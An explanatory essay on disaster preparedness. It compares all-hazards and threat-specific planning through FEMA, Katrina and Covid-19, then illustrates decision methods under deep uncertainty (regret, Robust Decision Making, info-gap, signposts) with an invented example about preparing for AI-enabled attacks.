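Civil emergency managers have also tried to prepare without knowing what will happen. Their method, all-hazards planning, is based on the observation that very different disasters create much of the same work. After a flood, a chemical leak or a bombing, officials may have to warn people, evacuate them, find them shelter, keep the radios working and agree on who is in command. Planners therefore prepare for these shared tasks once, then add an annex to the plan for each hazard that needs something extra.

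In an American county's plan, the section on evacuation might list routes, buses and shelters for any disaster. The annex for a nuclear power station would add only what is different about a radiation leak, such as checking the wind direction and handing out iodine tablets. The *National Response Framework*, the federal guide to disaster response, lists 15 common capabilities, including public warning, search and rescue, and mass care.

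Common functions, such as running a command centre, apply to a wider range of hazards than a respirator does. But a command centre doesn't stop a virus or a flood by itself, so its value depends on what the people in it can do.

### From civil defence to FEMA

In 1950 President Truman created a civil defence agency to prepare for a Soviet attack. Local officials had more use for help with floods and tornadoes, and during the 1970s the government increasingly let them spend civil defence money on preparing for natural disasters too. By then so many federal agencies handled disasters that state governors asked to deal with just one. President Carter merged several of them into the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in 1979.

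The all-hazards approach became official doctrine. *The Federal Emergency Management Agency Publication 1* (2010) includes the phrase "all hazards" in its account of the agency's purpose. The profession adopted the approach too, and the first principle in the International Association of Emergency Managers' *Principles of Emergency Management* (2007) is to consider all hazards and all phases of a disaster. According to evidence given to the House of Representatives, officials had added a terrorism annex to the federal response plan before September 2001.

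The all-hazards doctrine didn't guarantee balanced preparation for different hazards. FEMA put a lot of its early effort into preparing for nuclear war, and it responded so slowly to Hurricane Andrew in 1992 that some politicians wanted to abolish it. It improved under James Lee Witt, a former head of emergency management in Arkansas, who reorganised FEMA around natural disasters.

### What the terrorism money could buy

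After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress greatly increased its grants to state and local responders, mostly to prepare for terrorism. FEMA became part of the new Department of Homeland Security in 2003. GAO's *DHS’ Efforts to Enhance First Responders’ All-Hazards Capabilities Continue to Evolve*, published in July 2005, seven weeks before Hurricane Katrina, recorded these changes.

| Main purpose of the grants | 2001 | 2005 | Increase |
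|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | $130 million | $2,385 million | 18-fold |
| All hazards | $103 million | $960 million | 9-fold |

The all-hazards programmes had much more money than before, but a smaller share of the total. Their funding peaked at $1 billion in 2004, and the administration proposed cutting it to $720 million for 2006.

The department's planning scenarios also emphasised terrorism, with 12 of the 15 depicting terrorist attacks. The department used the scenarios to work out what responders needed to be able to do, and produced a list of 36 capabilities. GAO found that 30 of these, including all 24 for response and recovery, would also serve in natural or accidental disasters. Five of the six that served only against terrorism were for preventing attacks, and prevention is not possible for hazards such as hurricanes.

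The attack on the Pentagon shows why there is so much overlap. An expert told GAO that responders there had to handle a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and a crowd, and that they already had routines for each.

Officials at the department estimated that about 80% of the necessary tasks were the same in every scenario. If $s$ is the share of tasks in common, and all tasks cost the same, preparing for $n$ scenarios together costs

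$$\frac{s+n(1-s)}{n}$$

as much as preparing for each separately. With 15 scenarios and 80% in common, this is about a quarter. The real saving could be much smaller, because the tasks that differ may be the expensive ones. Telling the public about an epidemic is cheap compared with developing a vaccine.

GAO's count also makes the capabilities sound broader than they are, because GAO classed any capability that wasn't specific to terrorism as all-hazards. This included isolation and quarantine, which don't help after an earthquake. The count doesn't show how much of each capability a large disaster would need, and GAO noted that a terrorist attack could require more capabilities at once.

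Still, the overlap meant that a county could have spent much of its terrorism money on equipment that also helped in a hurricane. But when GAO interviewed officials from 69 responder departments and state agencies in ten states, many complained that the grant rules were too restrictive and the money too focused on terrorism. The Department of Homeland Security said it had allowed more flexibility for 2005, though it also said that earlier rules had permitted equipment with both uses.

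### Why the response to Katrina failed

Hurricane Katrina reached the Gulf coast on 29 August 2005 and killed roughly 1,400 people. Levees failed, and most of New Orleans flooded while tens of thousands of people were still in the city. Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005) predicted that people would argue for years about how much the focus on terrorism had hurt the response.

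There is some evidence that it did. The reorganisation had moved preparedness grants out of FEMA, which separated the people who paid for plans from those who would carry them out. FEMA also had many vacant posts and had lost experienced staff. In July 2004 it paid for an exercise called Hurricane Pam, in which a fictional storm flooded New Orleans, but planners postponed some of the follow-up work for lack of money.

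Congressional investigators found many other failures that the shift cannot explain. In *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), a House select committee criticised the mayor for waiting until less than a day before landfall to order a mandatory evacuation, and local and state officials for failing to evacuate people who had no cars. The homeland security secretary, Michael Chertoff, did not declare the storm an incident of national significance until the evening after landfall. He never used the annex for catastrophes, which would have let federal agencies send help without waiting for states to request it. Michael Brown, who ran FEMA, had little background in emergency management.

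None of these decisions required more money for natural disasters. A major hurricane was one of the department's 15 scenarios, and a recent exercise had covered almost exactly this disaster. Forecasters also gave officials good warning by predicting Katrina's path accurately, but the officials still acted too late.

The Coast Guard is a useful comparison, because it too had moved into the Department of Homeland Security and taken on more counterterrorism work. It rescued more than 33,000 people. Its crews practised search and rescue every week, moved aircraft out of the storm's path beforehand and could act without waiting for orders from Washington. If the department's priorities had been the main cause of the failure, the Coast Guard should have struggled as well. (The comparison isn't perfect, because the Coast Guard had its own boats and aircraft, while FEMA mainly coordinates other people's.)

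The shift towards terrorism therefore probably made a bad response worse, but leadership and execution seem to have mattered more. The levees were a separate problem. Engineering faults had left parts of the system weaker than its designers intended, and better planning for shelters would not have prevented the flooding.

Katrina also shows that listing a capability is little evidence that it will work in a disaster. Communications and evacuation were on everyone's list, and both broke down. The storm destroyed telephone lines and radio towers, so commanders often couldn't find out what was happening, let alone coordinate. A terrorist who blew up the levees would have caused many of the same problems. In 2006 Congress returned most preparedness work to FEMA and required its administrator to have experience in emergency management.

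### The UK's influenza plan

The United Kingdom entered the Covid-19 pandemic with a plan that was narrower than it appeared. Its 2011 strategy was for pandemic influenza. The government claimed that officials could adapt it to other infectious diseases, such as SARS, a severe respiratory disease caused by another coronavirus in 2003, but they had not seriously tested whether they could.

In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, its chair, the retired judge Heather Hallett, concluded that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's 2011 strategy rested on the assumption that nobody could stop a new virus from spreading, so it focused on treating the sick and coping with the deaths. It included little on mass testing, large-scale contact tracing or lockdowns. Ministers had not updated it in nearly a decade, and they largely abandoned it when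 Covid-19 arrived.

The assumption made more sense for influenza than for a coronavirus. People with influenza tend to infect others within about three days, which leaves contact tracers very little time. The original Covid-19 virus took roughly five days, and SARS was slower still. A plan that treated influenza as the standard case therefore ruled out measures that could have worked against some other viruses.

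The stockpile of protective equipment had the same bias, because it was meant for an influenza pandemic. In 2019 government advisers recommended adding gowns, but nobody had bought any before Covid-19, according to the National Audit Office.

The method of assessing risk was partly to blame. Officials chose one "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk. The scenario for pandemic influenza involved as many as 820,000 deaths, and the scenario for a new infectious disease in the 2017 public risk register involved about 100. A coronavirus that spread as widely as influenza fell between the two, so neither scenario prompted officials to prepare for it. Davis, the RAND analyst, found the same weakness in military planning when planners studied each war under a single set of assumptions.

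Hallett recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios for each kind of emergency, with more attention to preventing the harm as well as coping with it. She also wanted:

- a much simpler system, with a single cabinet-level committee responsible for it;
- a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with published results;
- outside "red teams" to challenge official plans;
- an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness and report on its state.

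In 2016 UK officials rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, which exposed serious gaps in areas such as social care. By June 2020 they had completed only eight of its 22 recommendations. Some staff had moved to planning for a no-deal exit from the European Union.

A better plan might not have saved as many lives as this suggests. New Zealand's pandemic plan was also for influenza. In March 2020 its government abandoned the plan's approach and tried to eliminate the virus, and very few people died in the first two years. New Zealand's remoteness helped, but its case shows that a government can recover from a plan with the wrong assumptions if it notices quickly.

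### South Korea after MERS

South Korea had recently fought a virus related to the one that causes Covid-19. In 2015 a traveller brought MERS back from the Middle East, and it spread through several hospitals. The outbreak infected 186 people and killed 38. Testing was slow at first, and officials refused to say which hospitals had cases, so other patients kept going to them.

The government then changed the law and its procedures. Health officials could now collect phone location data and card payment records to trace infected people's movements, and regulators could approve new diagnostic tests quickly in an emergency. The government also expanded its disease-control agency and its supply of hospital isolation rooms.

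In December 2019, as Reuters later reported, about two dozen South Korean specialists rehearsed a scenario in which a family catches an unknown pneumonia on a trip to China. On 27 January 2020, officials asked more than 20 companies to develop tests for the new coronavirus. Regulators approved the first test on 4 February, when the country had fewer than 20 confirmed cases.

By the end of 2020, about 900 people had died of Covid-19 in South Korea and more than 70,000 in the UK, roughly 60 times as many per head. South Korea had large waves of infection in 2022, but by then most adults had received a vaccine.

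Only part of South Korea's preparation was specific to MERS, so this is only partly a success for preparing against a specific threat. Knowing how coronaviruses spread helped officials take the threat seriously and protect hospitals. But the emergency approval procedure would have worked for tests for almost any virus, and contact tracers can use location data for many diseases that spread slowly enough. South Korea used its experience with MERS to find and repair weaknesses in its general system.

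British officials had a chance to learn the same lesson in February 2016, when they held Exercise Alice, which simulated a MERS outbreak in England. Participants asked for a paper on South Korea's experience and for more work on quarantine. Officials did little with the results, and the government did not publish them until 2021. The UK therefore had both influenza and coronavirus scenarios on record, but centred its plans on the influenza one.

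South Korea may also have done well because many people there were already used to wearing masks and vividly remembered the 2015 MERS outbreak. Experience of an outbreak probably makes people act faster, whether or not they have improved their plans. Planners preparing for AI-enabled attacks can't count on a smaller attack of the same kind coming first, so they would have to get that experience from exercises.

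### Do preparedness scores predict results?

Researchers have compared many countries to test whether general preparation works, because two countries are too few to settle it. Most have used the Global Health Security Index, which two American nonprofit research groups and the Economist Intelligence Unit published in October 2019. It gave each of 195 countries a score out of 100, covering its ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks and related matters such as the strength of its health system. The United States came first with 83.5 and the UK second with 77.9. South Korea was ninth and New Zealand 35th.

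The ranking soon looked like a poor guide to how countries would fare against COVID-19. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022), a study in *The Lancet*, compared 177 countries up to September 2021. After adjusting for differences such as age and climate, it found no meaningful association between preparedness scores and infection or fatality rates. Trust was a better predictor. The study estimated that infections would have been about 40% lower worldwide if people in every country had trusted each other as much as people in countries at the 75th percentile did. This estimate rests on a correlation, so raising trust might not have had that effect.

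The dispute is partly about how to count deaths. A country that is good at detecting outbreaks also records more of its Covid-19 deaths. Suppose a well-prepared country has 1,000 deaths per million and records 95% of them, while a badly prepared country has 1,500 and records 30%. The official figures would be 950 and 450 per million, and the well-prepared country would appear to have done about twice as badly.

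Age causes a similar problem, because Covid-19 is far more dangerous to old people and the countries with high scores tend to have more of them. Researchers can correct for this by dividing a country's deaths by the number they would expect from its age structure:

$$\text{comparative mortality ratio}=\frac{\text{deaths in the country}}{\sum_a N_a\,m_a},$$

where $N_a$ is the number of people in age group $a$ and $m_a$ is a standard death rate for that group. A ratio below 1 means that the country did better than its age structure would predict.

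Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) made both corrections in *BMJ Global Health*. They used excess deaths, which are deaths above the number expected in normal years, instead of official Covid-19 deaths. They found that countries with higher scores did have lower mortality ratios. Some of the researchers had helped to create the index, so they had an interest in the result, but any fair comparison would need these corrections.

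Many poor countries don't register most deaths, so researchers estimate excess deaths there with statistical models. If a model uses a country's wealth or health system as an input, some of the association between preparedness and excess deaths may come from the model. Wealthier countries also tend to score higher on preparedness, and wealth helps people survive an epidemic in many ways.

The better-measured study therefore suggests that general capacity helps somewhat, but not that it is enough. The United States remained a clear exception, with the highest score and one of the worst records among rich countries. The index measured resources such as laboratories and plans, but could not measure whether a country's leaders would use them well. Investigators of the response to Hurricane Katrina had found a similar gap between having a capability and using it.

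### The move to "risk-informed" planning

In March 2025 President Trump ordered the federal government to move away from all-hazards planning. His order, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*, directs officials to review critical infrastructure policies and recommend a shift to a "risk-informed approach". A separate review of preparedness and response policies is also meant to move away from all-hazards planning. The order calls for a National Risk Register that quantifies natural and deliberate threats to infrastructure, for officials to use in setting budgets. It also calls for states, local governments and individuals to play a larger part in preparedness.

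All-hazards planning identifies functions needed in many kinds of disaster, but a weakness is that it doesn't determine how much of each to buy. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) raised this problem in 2005, when it found that the Department of Homeland Security had chosen its 15 scenarios without considering how likely each was. GAO also could not tell how the department would decide which gaps to close first.

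Planners can combine threat-agnostic and threat-specific approaches. After Katrina, FEMA described its mission as protecting the country from all hazards through a "risk-based" system. The Biden administration's *National Resilience Strategy* (2025) called for risk-informed approaches that favour investments with several benefits. For example, a county can use local flood and earthquake risks to decide how many rescue teams it needs, and still train every team for both.

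The Trump administration's strategy was due in June 2025, 90 days after the order, but the president issued it a year late, on 23 June 2026, according to the White House's *Presidential Message on National Preparedness Month* (2026). The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) states that the all-hazards approach "has reached the limit of its utility", citing the rising cost of disasters to taxpayers. Rising costs are weak evidence against the approach, because storms can get worse or people can build more houses near the coast, however well emergency managers plan.

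The risk register was due in November 2025, but the 2026 strategy still refers to it as something to implement. FEMA's existing National Risk Index shows communities how exposed they are to natural disasters. GAO's *Disaster Risk* (2026) found that the index doesn't help emergency managers apply its information, and that FEMA doesn't ask them whether it is useful. Planners estimating the risk of a new kind of AI-enabled attack would have far less data than the index has on floods.

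The order's practical effects are hard to separate from those of cuts that began for other reasons. NACo, which represents America's counties, noted in *White House signs executive order examining state and local preparedness* that the order itself moved no costs to the states and mainly called for recommendations. Yet David Richardson, who led FEMA for much of 2025, took the job with a plan to cut its headquarters from about 6,000 staff to no more than 2,000, according to NPR's *He tried to eliminate FEMA* (2026). The administration has since dropped the idea of abolishing the agency. But more than 4,300 employees left in the 2025 fiscal year and another 2,500 by the following May, according to GAO figures in UA.News' *Trump administration considers reducing FEMA centralization*.

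FEMA's new administrator, Cameron Hamilton, wants a narrower agency, and complained in a statement to the Senate that it had become overextended by trying to manage every type of emergency (Hamilton 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* reports that the government deployed FEMA eleven times in 2022 and 2023 for incidents outside the main disaster law. This supports his point about workload, but it is also evidence that common functions are useful, since officials kept finding new work for them.

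*A Redefinition of “Emergency Management” Could Upend FEMA’s Mission* (Gardner, 2026) reports that Hamilton redefined emergency management in September 2026 as the "strategic coordination of emergency services". The profession's 2007 definition had also included reducing people's vulnerability before a disaster. Reducing vulnerability in advance may matter most for AI-enabled threats, because a society has to install clean air systems and safer software before an attack.

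Hamilton expects states to take on more of the work, but they may not be ready. *Key Insights* (2026), from NEMA, the association of state emergency managers, reports that 1,245 of 8,613 state posts in emergency management and homeland security, about one in seven, are vacant. Brown (2026) reports in *FEMA's future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain* that states also don't know how much federal aid to expect. If they lose common functions such as trained staff and emergency centres, they will be less prepared for both forecast and unforecast threats. No public evidence yet shows that better-targeted investments are making up for those losses.

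### All hazards on a global scale

Some researchers want to extend the all-hazards approach to disasters far larger than any that FEMA has faced. Rumtin Sepasspour, co-founder of the advocacy organisation Global Shield, argues that governments usually make policy for one global catastrophic risk at a time and so miss measures that would reduce several. In *A new “all-hazards” approach for reducing multiple catastrophic threats* (2023), he traces nuclear war, pandemics and dangerous technologies to shared causes, such as competition between powerful countries.

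His argument works best when different catastrophes would do similar damage. A nuclear war, an asteroid impact or a very large volcanic eruption could each block enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world. A plan for producing and sharing food without normal harvests would help after any of them. It would do much less in a pandemic, when the crops would still grow but the people who harvest and transport them might fall ill.

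Sepasspour recommends funding research into which measures would have such benefits. This is sensible, but it shows how early the work is. Emergency managers know that shelters are useful in both floods and fires because they have used them in both. Nobody has comparable experience of global catastrophes. Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards with escalation potential*, judge that current risk management systems are ill-equipped for the worst global cases.

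### What ordinary disasters don't pay for

Common functions depend on institutions that still work. In most disasters, damage is local and help comes from outside. Suppose each of 50 states has 100 rescue teams and a disaster in one state requires 1,000. That state can borrow the other 900 from its neighbours and states further away. If the same disaster strikes every state at once, each has only its own 100. In April 2020, for the first time, all 50 states were under federal major disaster declarations at the same time, and governors competed with each other to buy masks and ventilators.

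A pathogen that killed many more people than Covid-19 could keep emergency workers at home. An emergency plan might still name the right person to run each power station, but that person would need a way to get to work without catching the disease. Better coordination can help distribute respirators sensibly, but only if someone has bought them beforehand.

Ordinary disasters rarely justify buying them in such numbers. Let $S$ be what a piece of equipment saves each year in ordinary disasters, $p$ the yearly probability of an extreme event, $B$ the loss that the equipment would prevent in that event, and $K$ its yearly cost. It is worth buying if

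$$S+pB>K.$$

A hospital's backup generator may save more during ordinary power cuts than it costs ($S > K$), so planners don't need to agree on $p$ to justify buying it. A stockpile of respirators for every critical worker saves something in wildfires and bad influenza seasons, but probably far less than it costs. Suppose the stockpile costs $300 million a year, saves nothing in ordinary years and would prevent $1 trillion of losses in an extreme pandemic. It would then be worth buying only if $p$ is above 0.03% a year.

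The forecasts of a very large human-caused outbreak that Parry and colleagues collected fall on both sides of that threshold, so forecasters disagree enough to change the decision. The 2026 strategy tells planners to set aside "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". Planners who count an engineered pandemic among these in effect set $p$ to zero, and would not buy the stockpile at any price.

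## Choosing a mix when probabilities are disputed

Disagreement about probabilities affects both whether planners buy a stockpile and how they divide a budget between broad and tailored defences. Several methods let them compare plans without first agreeing on the probabilities. An invented example shows how these methods work and why they sometimes give different answers.

Suppose an attack costs 100 if nobody has prepared for it. The attack might be the one that planners forecast, a variant of it, or something nobody foresaw. Planners can spend the same budget in three ways:

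- A tailored plan stops 90% of the damage from the forecast attack, 40% from a variant and none from an unforeseen attack.
- A broad plan stops 60% of the damage whatever comes.
- A mixed plan gives half the money to each kind of defence. The half-funded tailored measures stop 70%, 30% and 0%, and the half-funded broad measures stop 45%.

Half the money buys more than half the protection because planners buy the most effective measures first. The two layers in the mixed plan act independently, so if the forecast attack comes, 30% of the damage gets past the tailored layer and 55% of that gets past the broad one, leaving damage of 100 × 0.3 × 0.55 = 16.5.

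| Plan | Loss from forecast attack | Loss from variant | Loss from unforeseen attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored | 10 | 60 | 100 |
| Broad | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Mixed | 16.5 | 38.5 | 55 |

Each plan is the best of the three against one kind of attack, so planners need some rule for choosing.

### Worst losses and regrets

The most cautious rule is to choose the plan with the smallest worst loss. The worst losses are 100 for the tailored plan, 55 for the mixed plan and 40 for the broad plan, so a planner who follows this rule chooses the broad plan.

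This rule makes sense against an attacker who can see the defences and switch to any route, because they would pick the most damaging one. It makes less sense against a natural disease, or an attacker who knows only one recipe. Planners following the rule would choose the broad plan even if everybody were 99% sure that the forecast attack was coming. The broad plan's expected loss would then be 40, nearly four times the tailored plan's 10.9.

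A less pessimistic rule uses regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan for that future. If $L(d,i)$ is the loss when plan $d$ meets attack $i$, the regret is

$$R(d,i)=L(d,i)-\min_{d'}L(d',i).$$

| Plan | Regret, forecast attack | Regret, variant | Regret, unforeseen attack | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored | 0 | 21.5 | 60 | 60 |
| Broad | 30 | 1.5 | 0 | 30 |
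| Mixed | 6.5 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

A planner who wants to minimise maximum regret chooses the mixed plan, because it never does much worse than the best option. The broad plan does much worse if the forecast turns out to be right.

Neither rule uses probabilities, so planners can apply both without agreeing on a forecast. But the two rules lead to different plans, and the choice between them depends partly on how much weight planners give the worst case.

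### Finding the probabilities that matter

Planners can also work out how probable the forecast attack would have to be for each plan to come out ahead. Leave out the variant for simplicity, and let $p$ be the probability that the forecast is right. The expected losses are

$$\text{tailored}=100-90p,\qquad \text{mixed}=55-38.5p,\qquad \text{broad}=40.$$

The broad plan has the lowest expected loss if $p$ is below 0.39, the tailored plan if $p$ is above 0.87, and the mixed plan in between.

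This can settle some arguments without settling the forecast. Suppose one planner puts $p$ at 45% and another at 80%. If they could choose only between the broad and tailored plans, they would disagree, because the break-even point is 67%. Once the mixed plan is available, both prefer it. They still disagree about the threat, but it no longer affects what they buy. (A colleague who puts $p$ at 20% would still want the broad plan, but would expect to lose only 7.3 more with the mixed one.)

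### When the broad plan works badly

So far we have assumed that the broad plan stops 60% of the damage. If it stops only 20%, the loss is 80 each time, and the tailored plan is better whenever $p$ exceeds 0.22, rather than 0.67. A planner who thinks the forecast has an even chance of being right would then switch from the broad plan to the tailored one.

The disappointing care-home trials of cleaner air suggest that a gap of this size is realistic. Measuring how well a broad defence works can therefore matter as much as forecasting the threat. It may also be easier, because a government can commission a trial of respirators in a power station but can't test a forecast of an attack by experiment.

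The mixed plan also depends on assumptions unrelated to the forecast. Planners sometimes call an assumption "load-bearing" if the plan fails without it. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the choice.

| Assumption | Broad is best if $p$ is | Mixed is best if $p$ is | Tailored is best if $p$ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | Below 0.39 | 0.39–0.87 | Above 0.87 |
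| Broad measures stop a third as much | Below 0.08 | 0.08–0.49 | Above 0.49 |
| The two layers stop the same damage | Below 0.60 | 0.60–0.69 | Above 0.69 |
| Half the money stops half as much | Below 0.67 | Never | Above 0.67 |

In the third row, one layer stops only damage that the other would have stopped anyway. This might happen if both layers relied on the same staff and failed whenever those staff were absent. The mixed plan is then the best choice only in a narrow range.

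In the last row, the first half of the money is no more useful than the second, and the mixed plan never has the lowest expected loss. Its largest regret also rises to 30, the same as the broad plan's. A compromise is therefore not always the safe choice. The mixed plan's advantage in this example comes mostly from diminishing returns, which planners would need to check for. Returns could even increase, because a stockpile that equips only half of a power station's workers may not keep the station running.

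### Robust Decision Making

An analyst can test four assumptions by hand. A real budget might depend on thirty, and they could interact. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed Robust Decision Making (RDM) around 2000 for problems like this. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its purpose as reaching better decisions, not making better predictions. The steps are roughly these:

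1. Officials and analysts list some candidate plans, the quantities they are unsure about, and what would count as failure. Analysts build a computer model that connects them.
2. The computer runs every plan through thousands of futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertain quantities.
3. An algorithm looks for clusters of failure, which are a few simple conditions that most of the failures have in common.
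4. Officials revise the plans to deal with those conditions, or think of new ones, and run the model again.
5. Analysts search for futures that would overturn the conclusion. Officials then choose among the surviving plans, knowing what each one gives up.

Davis tested military forces similarly, by varying the warning time and the enemy's speed. Traditional scenario planners, by contrast, often use only two or three futures.

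Suppose planners in the invented example count any loss above 60 as a failure, and think the broad layer of the mixed plan might stop anything from 0% to 60% of the damage. The mixed plan never fails against the forecast attack, because the tailored layer alone keeps the loss to 30. It fails against a variant if the broad layer stops less than about 14%, and against an unforeseen attack if that layer stops less than 40%.

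The plan's failures therefore cluster mainly where the attack is unforeseen and broad defences work slightly worse than the assumed 45%. Planners could address this by moving some of the money for tailored defences to fitting masks and holding drills, then checking whether the new plan still does well enough against the forecast attack.

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an early RDM study of climate policy by Robalino and Lempert, who compared a carbon tax, subsidies for cleaner technology, and both together. Their model simulated many energy users whose choices affected the economy and each other. They selected 1,611 plausible combinations of the model's settings, identified the five uncertain quantities that mattered most, and calculated each policy's regret as those five varied.

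The combined policy could do better than the tax alone if energy users differed in their preferences, and if either the technology became cheaper with scale or users could learn about it by adopting it. Robalino and Lempert mapped which policy was best for different probabilities of serious climate damage and of an economy that behaved in these ways. The combined policy was better when both probabilities were moderate or high. The map extends the method of finding the values of $p$ at which the choice changes to two probabilities. Two people who disagree about these probabilities could find their beliefs on the map and see whether their disagreement affects the decision.

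During the process, planners can revise both the plans and the set of futures they consider. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* gives the example of flood walls, where a first analysis might suggest a new arrangement of walls and also show that the list of possible floods needs more cases that would distinguish between arrangements.

RDM usually leaves the final choice to officials. As Mogensen and Thorstad point out, its developers sometimes deny that it determines the best strategy, and say that it reduces a complicated problem to a few important trade-offs. In the invented example, officials would learn that the choice depends mostly on $p$ and on how well the broad measures work. Many officials would like more than that, but they would know what to investigate next.

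### How wrong can the forecast be?

In info-gap analysis, which Yakov Ben-Haim developed, planners start with a best estimate and a result they could accept. They then work out how wrong the estimate can be before a plan fails to deliver that result. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) defends the principle behind this method, which is that people facing severe uncertainty should look for a good enough outcome under the widest set of circumstances instead of the highest expected value.

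This example again leaves out the variant and takes 0.9 as the planners' best estimate of $p$. The table shows how low $p$ can fall before each plan's expected loss exceeds what the planners can accept.

| Largest acceptable expected loss | Tailored | Mixed | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.56 | 0.13 | Any value is acceptable |
| 30 | 0.78 | 0.65 | No value is acceptable |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.91 | No value is acceptable |

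If planners can accept an expected loss of 50, the broad plan is the most robust, because it meets the target however wrong the forecast is. If they can accept only 30, the mixed plan tolerates the largest forecast error. If they insist on 20, only the tailored plan meets the target at the best estimate, and it misses the target if the estimate is too high by much more than a hundredth. Planners who demand a very low expected loss therefore have to rely on their forecast being right.

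Info-gap analysis needs a starting estimate, which planners facing an unfamiliar AI threat may not have. A plan that tolerates a large error around an estimated probability of 0.9 may be a poor choice if the true probability is 0.1. The method is therefore most useful when planners trust their forecast somewhat but want to know how much their choice depends on it.

To explain why planners might settle for "good enough", Mogensen and Thorstad compare the idea to approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. A plan gets one vote for each future in which it does well enough, and the plan with the most votes wins. If the largest acceptable loss is 45, the broad plan is acceptable under all three kinds of attack, the mixed plan under two and the tailored plan only under the forecast attack. But the result depends on the limit: at 20, the tailored and mixed plans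 are each acceptable under one kind of attack, and the broad plan under none.

### Waiting for a signpost

All three plans spend the whole budget at once. Planners could instead spend part of it now and decide on the rest when they know more. Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways is a method for doing this. Planners map the possible actions, the conditions under which each would stop being good enough, and the other actions they could still switch to. They also agree in advance on signposts, which are observable signs that trigger a change of plan.

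In *Supporting DMDU*, Kwakkel and Haasnoot classify methods for decisions under deep uncertainty by the building blocks they share. Planners can therefore combine the methods, for example by using RDM to find where a plan fails and then choosing a signpost that would warn them of that failure.

In the invented example, planners could spend half the budget on broad measures, which both the broad and the mixed plan include, and hold the rest in reserve. If a signpost indicates that the forecast attack is coming, they buy the tailored measures, and the loss is 16.5. If it indicates something else, they complete the broad plan, and the loss is 40. If the attack comes before they have spent the reserve and finished building, they have only the half-funded broad measures, and the loss is 55.

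Let $r$ be the probability that the signpost appears early enough. If it always identifies the right attack, the expected loss from waiting is

$$r\,[16.5p+40(1-p)]+55(1-r)=55-r\,(15+23.5p).$$

The table compares this with the best plan that spends everything now.

| Probability that the forecast is right | Best plan without waiting | Its expected loss | Waiting is better if $r$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
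| 20% | Broad | 40 | 76% |
| 39% | Broad or mixed | 40 | 62% |
| 50% | Mixed | 35.8 | 72% |
| 80% | Mixed | 24.2 | 91% |
| 95% | Tailored | 14.5 | Never |

Waiting is easiest to justify when planners are least sure which plan to buy. If the forecast is almost certainly right, they would learn little from a signpost, and the reserve is too small to buy the full tailored plan later.

If $p$ is 50% and the signpost has a 90% chance of coming in time, waiting cuts the expected loss from 35.8 to about 30.9. If that chance is only 50%, waiting raises it to 41.6, which is worse than buying the broad plan. Planners therefore have to estimate lead time before they decide to wait.

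Now suppose the signpost always comes in time but sometimes points to the wrong attack. If it misses the forecast attack, planners complete the broad plan and lose 40 instead of 16.5. If it wrongly points to the forecast attack, they buy tailored measures and lose 55 instead of 40. At a $p$ of 50%, waiting still beats the mixed plan if the signpost is right at least 61% of the time. A late signpost does more harm here than a wrong one because it leaves half the budget unspent.

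That comparison understates the damage from false alarms, because planners in the example receive only one signal, while real officials might receive many. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, warns that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while missed signals let harm build up undetected.

### Trip wires or reassessment

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study, suggest some signs that planners could watch for. One is an AI system that can complete a software project of several weeks on its own. Another is AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume slow progress. (Language models wrote most of the study's first draft, which human researchers directed, checked and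 revised.)

Sarma and colleagues would use such signs to organise regular reassessment, and advise against treating them as trip wires that automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten benchmarks that were meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people argue about their significance when AI reaches them, and the response needed may be one that nobody could have planned.

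Mengesha proposes firmer commitments, with a public authority keeping a library of crisis scenarios and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies filing plans for each. In its plan, an organisation would state what would trigger action, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority could then find gaps and conflicts before a crisis. An organisation might also post a bond, which it would lose if the trigger in its plan occurred and it did nothing.

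Both have a point, and the better approach probably depends on how much waste or disruption the response would cause if the warning were false. In the example, time spent debating a signpost lowers $r$, so reassessment can use up the warning time that made waiting worthwhile. Committing to release a reserve fund, or to start work on a tailored measure, wastes relatively little if the warning is false. Closing a city on an automatic trigger would be much harder to defend.

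Mengesha also expects companies to resist, because clear triggers limit how they can respond. Publishing the plans might still help even if companies had no legal duty to follow them, since a hospital could at least find out whether its cloud provider intended to shut down in the same emergency. But a non-binding plan is a weak reason to spend less on defence now.

### Which futures to include

The result of every rule in the example depends on which attacks are listed as possible. If planners leave out the unforeseen attack, the worst loss is 38.5 for the mixed plan and 40 for the broad one, so planners following the most cautious rule would now choose the mixed plan. The people who draw up the list can therefore change which plan is chosen without altering any of the calculations.

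*Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process* (Popper, 2022) describes how this happens in the US Department of Defense. All the armed services must approve its scenarios, which takes long negotiations. Once everyone has agreed, nobody wants to reopen the list, partly because a new scenario might make one service's programmes look bad. Uncertainties missing from the approved scenarios then drop out of the planning, although the scenarios were supposed to help people think about uncertainty.

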